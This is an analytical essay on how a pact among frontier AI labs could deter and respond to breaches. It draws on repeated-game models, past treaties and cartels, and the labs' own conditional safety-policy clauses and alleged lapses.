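Suppose each lab other than A and B has a 30% chance of seeing Lab A's breach and an independent 30% chance of seeing Lab B's response. Each of these labs then has a 21% chance of seeing the response but not the breach. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is 21% with three labs in total, 61% with six and 91% with twelve. Private retaliation is therefore much more dangerous in a large group.

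In a closely related 2013 model by T. Renee Bowen, David Kreps and Andrzej Skrzypacz, a community enforces a rule, but only two members know the facts that would justify an exception, so everyone else may mistake a justified act for a violation. The informed partner can help by excusing the act beforehand or forgiving it afterwards. Here the informed partner is Lab A, which has no wish to vouch for Lab B's retaliation, so an auditor or joint body would have to do it.

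Without such a referee, each side may believe it is the injured party. Herrera and Kydd's *Don't Look Back in Anger* is about states that blame each other for starting a conflict and see their own acts as justified retaliation. In its model, strategies that demand atonement for past misdeeds do worse than strategies that don't. If two labs disagree about who cheated first, each could wait a long time for the other to apologize.

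A public record can help labs tell a sanction from a new defection. In Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. A register of labs could mark Lab A as under sanction and Lab B as in good standing. Lab C would then know that Lab B isn't committing a breach when it withholds cooperation from Lab A.

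Cooperation also depends on what the record includes. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models people who see a few of a stranger's past actions before dealing with that stranger. If observers learn only that two people had a dispute, and not who caused it, full cooperation is possible only when the cheat gains less than half of what the victim loses. For example, if the cheat gains 4, the victim must lose more than 8. But if observers see only how someone treated cooperative partners, cooperation is possible in any prisoner's dilemma, because retaliation against a cheat never appears on the record. These results concern very large populations of strangers, so they suggest how to design a register for a few labs but don't show that it would work.

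### Labs that would never comply

Contagion also depends on everyone being willing to cooperate. Ellison himself noted that one "crazy" player who always defected would defeat contagious strategies, and that it is fairly implausible to assume everyone in a large population is rational. Heller and Mohlin point out that people in experiments don't seem to play contagious strategies.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove the caveat formally in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. In their model, players are anonymous, so they can't punish a defector individually, and each player might be a "bad apple" who always defects. As the group grows, cooperation becomes impossible, however patient the players are and even if everyone sees every action.

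In a large group, a rational player can defect and pass for a bad apple. If a group of a thousand probably contains about 50 bad apples, nobody can infer much from seeing 51 defections. The extra defection hardly changes how the others behave, so the imitator escapes almost all the consequences. Since every rational player can reason this way, they all defect.

One more defector stands out much more in a group of six than in a very large group. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure detectability by how much a player's switch to constant defection changes the probability of each possible number of defectors. With a 5% chance that any given lab is a bad apple, this measure is 90% for three labs, 77% for six and 57% for twelve, but only 18% for a hundred. The theorem therefore suggests that cooperation gets harder as the number of labs grows, but it doesn't rule out cooperation among today's frontier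 labs.

In their later work on bad apples, Sugaya and Wolitzky drop the assumption of anonymity and ask whether the group can hold a defector's payoff below the average. If it can't, rational players again prefer to behave like defectors, though compulsory fines can prevent this.

In the running example, Lab A earns 14 a quarter if it defects openly while the other five labs comply and earn 8.4 each. A penalty has to exceed 5.6 a quarter to leave Lab A worse off than the compliant labs. Otherwise, those labs see a known defector earning at least as much as they do, and compliance becomes harder to defend to their own investors. The penalty therefore matters for the other labs' decisions even when it can't make Lab A comply.

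### Group size in the laboratory

An experiment on repeated prisoner's dilemmas gives some idea of how strongly people react to the number of others they must rely on. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) assigned 252 students to four versions of the game. Each student played 20 repeated games with changing groups of strangers, and each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round.

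Everyone earned $20 in a round if the whole group cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Whatever the others did, a player gained $9 by defecting in the high-cost version and $1 in the low-cost version. Players learned only whether all the others had cooperated, so one defector was enough to make cooperation fail for everybody else. The table shows behaviour in the last five games, after the students had gained experience.

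| Players | Gain from defecting | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 35.7% | 18.4% |

At the high cost, going from two players to four nearly eliminated cooperation. At the low cost, most people in groups of four cooperated at first, but cooperation fell by about half in later rounds. In groups of ten, no player saw all nine others cooperate in the last five games.

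Vespa and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each player must trust the others. If any defection ends the agreement, complying is worthwhile only when the chance that all the others comply exceeds G/L, the gain from a quarter of cheating divided by the value of future cooperation. Assuming that their decisions are independent, the trust a lab needs in each of them is

$$\left(\frac{G}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}$$

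With G at 4 and L at 16, the minimum trust Lab B needs in each rival is 50% with three labs, 76% with six and 88% with twelve. If a scandal lowered its trust in each rival from 80% to 70%, Lab B would still be willing to restart an agreement among three labs, but not among six. With twelve labs, it would have been unwilling even at 80%.

The model predicted later cooperation better than first-round choices, when a low cost encouraged people to try cooperating even in fairly large groups. It also assumes the harshest rule, under which one defector ruins the outcome for everyone. An agreement that can continue without Lab A needs less trust than the model implies.

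When groups of four could exchange messages before playing the high-cost game, 95% cooperated in the first round and 80% in later rounds, compared with 3.5% and 0.6% without messages. Messages failed to produce lasting cooperation only when Vespa and colleagues made future rounds so unlikely that cooperation was barely worthwhile in theory. Labs might therefore prevent a collapse that none of them wants by publicly promising, within days of a breach, to stay in the agreement. But labs have more at stake than students playing for a few dollars, and antitrust law may make their lawyers wary of such communication.

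### Whether fear of collapse deters cheating

The threat of ending the agreement after a single breach deters Lab A less if other labs' accidents might end it anyway, because Lab A then has less to lose by cheating. Its loss of 16 under the grim trigger assumed that the agreement would last unless Lab A cheated.

Suppose each of the other labs has a 2% chance per quarter of a known breach, deliberate or accidental, and any known breach ends the agreement. With n labs in total, the chance that the agreement survives the others' conduct is then 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ each quarter. Lab A should multiply its discount factor of 0.8 by this chance, since future cooperation has value only if the agreement survives. If Lab A breaches, an alternative to ending the agreement is to penalize Lab A alone, at 4 units a quarter for eight quarters, while the other labs continue to cooperate.

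| Parties | Lab A's loss if a breach ends the agreement | Detection needed | Lab A's loss from an eight-quarter penalty | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 30% | 13.3 | 30% |
| 6 | 10.4 | 38% | 13.3 | 30% |
| 12 | 7.1 | 56% | 13.3 | 30% |

The earlier estimates of detection, which combine inspectors, independent rivals and leaks, were 43%, 39% and 50% for the three group sizes. At those rates, the penalty would deter Lab A at every group size, but the threat of collapse would barely deter it with six labs and would not deter it with twelve. If rivals all rely on one source, detection is too low for either response to deter Lab A with six or twelve labs.

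Fear that the agreement will collapse can also make detection less useful. A rival that discovers Lab A's breach still earns 8.4 a quarter if it keeps quiet and the others go on complying, but it would earn 6 if its report ended the agreement. The rival therefore has reason to hide what it knows, and Lab A has grounds to expect this.

### A response that keeps the others in

A graduated response starts with a limited penalty and becomes harsher if the breach is serious or continues, while everyone else keeps complying. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) study one version of this idea, limited retaliation, in which players defect for a fixed time after a deviation and then return to the cooperative plan. Their games end at a known deadline, unlike an open-ended pact, but if a pact set a fixed end to the penalty, the remaining labs would also know when to expect normal conditions again.

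Milder penalties deter defection less. Camera (2024) compares the grim strategy with a norm that combines direct sanctions and a cyclical sanction by the community. The milder norm gives players less reason to cooperate but more reason to carry out the punishment, which can make it preferable. In the running example, a penalty of 4 units a quarter for two quarters deters Lab A only if the probability of detection exceeds 69%. That threshold falls to 42% if the penalty lasts four quarters and 30% if it lasts eight.

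In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if specialized enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them alone to punish each deviation, once. The community threatens to withdraw cooperation only if the enforcers fail to do their job. No joint body yet has the power to punish AI labs, but if one did, this arrangement would mean that Lab B stays in the agreement when Lab A cheats, but might leave if the joint body refuses to act on proof.

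Some graduated rules rely on the other parties instead. Under the one Heller and Mohlin derive, players cooperate with anyone who has no observed defections, sometimes cooperate with anyone who has one, and defect against anyone who has two or more. The rule sustains cooperation only if defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator. This is true for a lab that mainly fears falling behind rivals that cheat. If a lab instead hopes to win a permanent lead while its rivals hold back, the condition fails, and forgiving its first breach would be risky.

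Graduated penalties usually start with a warning for the first offence, which suits accidents better than deliberate cheating. Suppose the penalty for a first offence is only 3 units and the chance of detection is 40% a quarter. Lab A can expect to cheat for two and a half quarters before getting caught, gaining 10 units. After losing 3 to the penalty, it would return to compliance 7 units ahead. If the cheating is secret research on successor models, one undetected project might be all the lab needs.

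The penalty should therefore depend on what Lab A did, how long it did it, and its past record. An accidental breach that the lab reports itself might lead only to extra inspections. For a deliberate breach, Lab A could be required to stop frontier research until the other labs have offset the advantage it gained, and then for some time longer. Without the extra time, Lab A would only return to where it started, which is the weakness Iklé saw in restoration. The agreement can set these terms in advance, so that the other labs know what will happen to Lab A before they decide whether to stay.

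## What followed past breaches in treaties, cartels and AI commitments

Past agreements give some idea of how many defections parties will tolerate before they stop complying themselves. Useful points of comparison are the number of parties, who detected the breach, who responded, and whether others left the agreement.

### A naval treaty that planned for cheating by outsiders

In March 1936 Britain, the United States, France and several members of the British Empire signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations in January and Italy declined to sign, so the treaty left out two of the five leading naval powers.

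The signatories expected that an outsider might build something larger than the treaty allowed, so they included an "escalator clause". It allowed a party to exceed the limits if an outsider did, but only after notifying the other parties and consulting them about keeping the increase small.

Early in 1938, the three main parties heard reports that Japan was building much bigger ships. They asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan refused. Without proof, they invoked the clause in March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had in fact begun building the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937, and Western navies went on underestimating its size for years.

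Nobody left the treaty, which lasted until war broke out in 1939. Not all the parties made full use of their new freedom. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 tons, and France said it would stay at 35,000 as long as no other power in continental Europe went higher. A single defector was enough to trigger the clause, but triggering it only raised the limit. Because the parties had to consult each other, none had to guess what the others would do next.

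The clause did little to deter Japan, which had never accepted the limits and lost only its head start. Even that loss came slowly, since the first American battleship built to the new limit entered service in 1943, more than a year after the *Yamato*. A pact among AI labs could copy the clause to keep its members in the pact when an outside lab races ahead, but it would need something else to deter the outsider.

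### One cheat among more than 150 members

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted international inspectors in 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste sites. Detection relied on both the inspectors and a member state's own intelligence, much as it would under the shared body proposed for AI treaties.

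The response was slow and came mainly from the United States. When the inspectors demanded access to the suspected sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States. A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the programme in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon and fourteen years after the inspectors' first findings.

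The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had more than 150 members when North Korea's breach came to light. They extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, with the dispute still unresolved, and none of the others withdrew in the twenty years after North Korea left.

Most members of the treaty did not want nuclear weapons and had little reason to fear North Korea's. South Korea and Japan had a great deal to fear, but both had American protection. As Roberts observed, many members cared too little about distant violations to help punish them. That indifference also protects a large agreement from a cascade of withdrawals, because a state that hardly minds a breach has no reason to leave over it. AI labs that sell to the same customers would mind a rival's breach much more, so the treaty's survival is only weak evidence that an agreement among them would survive one.

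### How cartels end

Cartels are closer to the labs' situation, because their members compete directly and can't go to court. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many case studies and statistical studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed quickly and others lasted more than a decade.

The review found no simple relationship between the number or size of the firms in an industry and the success of its cartels. The number of firms may still matter, because it can affect which cartels appear in the sample. Two or three firms may manage to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, so they are never counted as a cartel. Large groups usually need a trade association or similar body to organize them, and those that can't set one up may never form a cartel. The large cartels in the record are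 therefore the ones that had already found a way to coordinate despite their size.

Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. A cartel that divides sales according to last year's market has to renegotiate when demand shifts, and the argument over new shares can set off a price war that looks to outsiders like punishment for cheating. Members of an AI pact could have a similar argument whenever a new technique makes its limits outdated.

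In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that antitrust authorities had prosecuted. They estimated how a cartel's features affected its chance of ending at any given time, and separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that fell apart on their own. Cartels that agreed in advance how members would compensate one another were significantly less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, for example, companies that had sold more than their share bought from those that had sold less.

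Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have caused some of these collapses, or the cartels may have retaliated because they were already in trouble. Either way, the result counts against the idea that pacts are most stable when members regularly punish each other. In the repeated games described earlier, players rarely have to carry out a well-designed threat, so frequent retaliation is a sign that deterrence has failed.

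The study also supports the emphasis on patience. Changes in individual firms' finances affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. A lab close to bankruptcy may therefore endanger a pact more than a general rise in interest rates would.

### OPEC's open secret

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had thirteen members when it introduced formal production quotas in 1982. Breaches were easy to find because the trade press tracked tankers and estimated each country's output. In the mid-1980s, OPEC hired an outside accounting firm to check its members' production.

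Detection did little to stop OPEC members from exceeding their quotas. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated in 2014 that OPEC as a whole produced more than its quota 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Members seldom acted against those that overproduced. For several years Saudi Arabia instead kept prices up by cutting its own production, which fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985.

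When a cartel has many members, this kind of forgiveness is expensive for the member that provides it. If thirteen countries had equal quotas and twelve of them each produced 5% too much, the thirteenth would have to cut its output by 60% to keep the total unchanged. Saudi Arabia produced much more than the average member, so it could hold out longer.

Late in 1985, Saudi Arabia stopped restricting its output to support the price of oil and increased production. The price fell from nearly $30 a barrel to around $10 in 1986, which hurt every OPEC member, including those that had kept to their quotas. The members agreed on new quotas at the end of the year and soon began to exceed those too.

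Cheating didn't drive members out of OPEC, largely because membership required so little of them. An AI pact could likewise survive with every lab still a party and none limiting its research. It would also have no member able to do what Saudi Arabia could do in OPEC, which was to cut its own output to offset overproduction by others, because one lab can't cancel out another's extra research by doing less itself.

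In more recent agreements with Russia and other producers, OPEC has asked countries that exceed their quotas to make extra cuts later. Levenstein and Suslow found this kind of compensation in longer-lived cartels. For a lab, the equivalent would be to stop work until it has given up the time it gained by breaking its commitment.

### What the labs say they will do if rivals don't hold back

Some AI labs state in their own safety policies how they would respond to their rivals' conduct. These policies are voluntary, and no lab has signed another's.

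OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the safeguards that OpenAI requires once a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. If another developer releases such a system without comparable protection, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

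Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The requirement to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a revision to replace this text. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version when it classified the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity.

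Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026, when version 3.0 separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

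The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
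- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If it has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, and it could adopt that safeguard at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Anthropic (2026) describes this clarification as a minor update.

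In June, Anthropic went further in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. It wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic asked for several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others, and for rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Its wording, "We expect that we would", is weaker than a promise, and nobody has yet built the verification it depends on.

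Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many others would have to do so, or what evidence it would need.

### How a clause becomes a compliance threshold

Clauses like these make a lab's compliance threshold a published rule. OpenAI's threshold is one defection, since a single unprotected release by a rival lets it relax its requirements. Anthropic's second commitment also stops applying after one defection, because it holds only if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

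The number of labs greatly affects conditions that contain the word "all". Suppose each relevant rival has an independent 80% chance of meeting the safety standard, and a rival that meets it can prove this to Anthropic half the time.

| Relevant rivals | All of them meet the standard | At least one doesn't | All of them meet it and can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | 1% |
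| 11 | 9% | 91% | Almost 0% |

Adding labs makes OpenAI's permission to relax more likely to apply and Anthropic's duty less likely to apply. The last column matters most for Anthropic, whose commitment lapses if it can't tell whether rivals comply. Inspectors could therefore strengthen the pact even without catching anyone, by letting compliant labs prove that they comply. But only labs with highly capable models count, so the relevant number may stay small for some time.

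Anthropic's first commitment weakens with more labs for another reason. Imagine that the labs' progress is spread at random over a range of 24 months. The average gap between the leader and the runner-up is then

$$\frac{24}{n+1}$$

months, which is 6 months with three labs, 3.4 with six and 1.8 with twelve. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls slowing down in this situation "burning a lead". As he points out, a lab can only use as much time as its lead has bought. A crowded frontier leaves the leader with almost nothing to burn.

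OpenAI's clause limits how far a cascade can go. If six labs all had safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and Lab A dropped to 3, the other five could each drop to just above 3 under such a clause, but no lower. Without that limit, each lab might undercut the last. The clause still allows one lab to lower the standard for everybody. Its requirement not to increase overall risk also gets easier to meet as more labs relax their safeguards, because each further change adds less to the existing danger.

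Conditional promises can also help a group hold back. Carlsmith argues that the race to build superintelligence may be less like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

Carlsmith imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and if the other does, a 60% chance. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%. He doesn't put numbers on the outcomes in which humanity survives, but you might value a world led by your side at 100, a shared one at 80 and one led by the other side at 60, with extinction at 0.

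| What happens | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| You rush and get there first | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| The other side gets there first | 40% | 60 | 24 |
| Neither rushes | 90% | 80 | 72 |

If the other side holds back, you do better by holding back too, with a payoff of 72 rather than 50, but if it rushes, you do better to rush too. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, and a credible statement that you will slow down if others do could move the group from rushing to restraint. Anthropic's June statement makes sense in such a game, but it would be worthless in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

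The statement works only if rivals see the game the same way. Carlsmith notes that a player who doesn't believe in the risk will rush regardless. And if every lab waits for proof that the others have slowed, none will slow down. Felstead points to a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

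### Alleged breaches of AI commitments

Most known complaints about AI commitments concern documents that labs promised to publish. Many labs have promised model cards or system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and the safety tests it went through. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

| Alleged breach | Who noticed | What followed |
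|---|---|---|
| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card | Journalists, then campaigners and 60 British parliamentarians | Google published the card and denied breaking its commitments |
| OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card | Journalists | OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | xAI published one in August |
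| xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others | xAI published a model card in August |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, allegedly without safeguards that its own framework required | The Midas Project | OpenAI denied any breach |

Researchers at rival labs did speak up about Grok 4, which is some evidence that competitors will criticize one another. But they spoke for themselves, and they needed no secret source because anybody could see that the report was missing. Since every other lab could see it too, each might have left the complaint to somebody else.

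The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a breach can be hard to establish even when both the promise and the product are public. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity. Its framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale use of such models inside the company. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

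OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The framework's text partly supports both sides, since it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but not when listing the required safeguards. As Stigler argued about cartels, an unclear agreement is hard to police. An auditor with full access to OpenAI might have established what the company did, but not which reading of the framework was right.

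A lab can also avoid a breach by changing the rule. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic publicly recorded both changes and gave reasons for them, so outsiders could judge them. In a pact, the other parties would need a say in such revisions, because otherwise any lab could loosen a rule before breaking it.

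Some labs also write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic has a similar pair. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin alleges that the version Anthropic wrote for the law has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If Calvin is right, the secret research in Lab A's data centre would fall outside the only commitment that a regulator could enforce. In a long public reply to Calvin, Amodei defended Anthropic's record with examples such as its support for SB 53 and its delay of the Mythos model.

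### Did any rival invoke its clause?

No lab is publicly known to have used one of these clauses to relax its safeguards in response to a particular breach. OpenAI's clause would require a public announcement, so its use should be visible. After xAI released Grok 4, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that a rival had released a model without comparable safeguards, but it did not announce that it was relaxing its own.

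This is weak evidence of high thresholds. A missing document doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so most of the alleged breaches may not have met the conditions. A lab might also prefer to reinterpret its rules rather than announce that it is lowering them.

Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 is the clearest case of a lab loosening its commitments because of its rivals, and it didn't follow a detected breach. The company worried that it might pause while less careful developers went ahead, a situation it wrote "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The threshold model starts with a known defector, but Anthropic acted on the expectation of future defection. Better detection could ease that worry only if it also gave Anthropic evidence about what rivals were going to do.

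Labs have also slowed development unilaterally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next flagship model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and adds that smaller research projects continued. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

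A lab with a lead of a few months can delay six weeks and still be ahead, so such a delay is weak evidence of what a lab would do if it were about to fall behind.

Good conduct may spread too. Amodei argues that labs copy responsible practices because they compete for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in it. Zvi likes the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but worries that applicants will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks the labs have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised. Announcements of a practice can therefore spread faster than the practice itself, and an inspector is needed to check whether a lab has adopted it.

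### The breaches that nobody recorded

These cases can't show how often cheating is caught, because nobody knows how much cheating there was. In the 1930s Germany told Britain that its battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, the limit it had accepted in a separate agreement. The ship displaced more than 41,000 tons, but British naval intelligence believed the figure Germany had given. If the war had not opened Germany's archives, historians might have recorded that Germany kept the agreement.

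Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 81 cartels has the same gap. It includes only cartels that were eventually caught, so it can't show how long the most successful cartels lasted.

Undetected breaches also distort the record of which kinds of cheating are common. Suppose AI labs commit 20 breaches involving public documents and 20 involving secret research, and outsiders find 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The record would then contain 18 missing or late documents and only two secret projects. An observer might conclude that labs are careless about paperwork but honest about research, although both kinds of breach were equally common.

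Successful deterrence leaves even less evidence. A lab that decided not to cheat because of its inspectors has nothing to disclose, so the record may show no violations whether the inspectors prevented cheating or were never needed.

The record is better evidence of how others react to a breach, since nobody can leave an agreement over a breach they never hear about. But a few cases can't isolate the effect of the number of parties. The naval treaty had three main parties and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had more than 150, and neither lost a member over the breach. However, the naval treaty had an agreed response and frequent consultation, while most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little at stake. A pact among six AI labs would have to set up its own agreed response and consultation, and it could hardly count on most of its members having little at stake.
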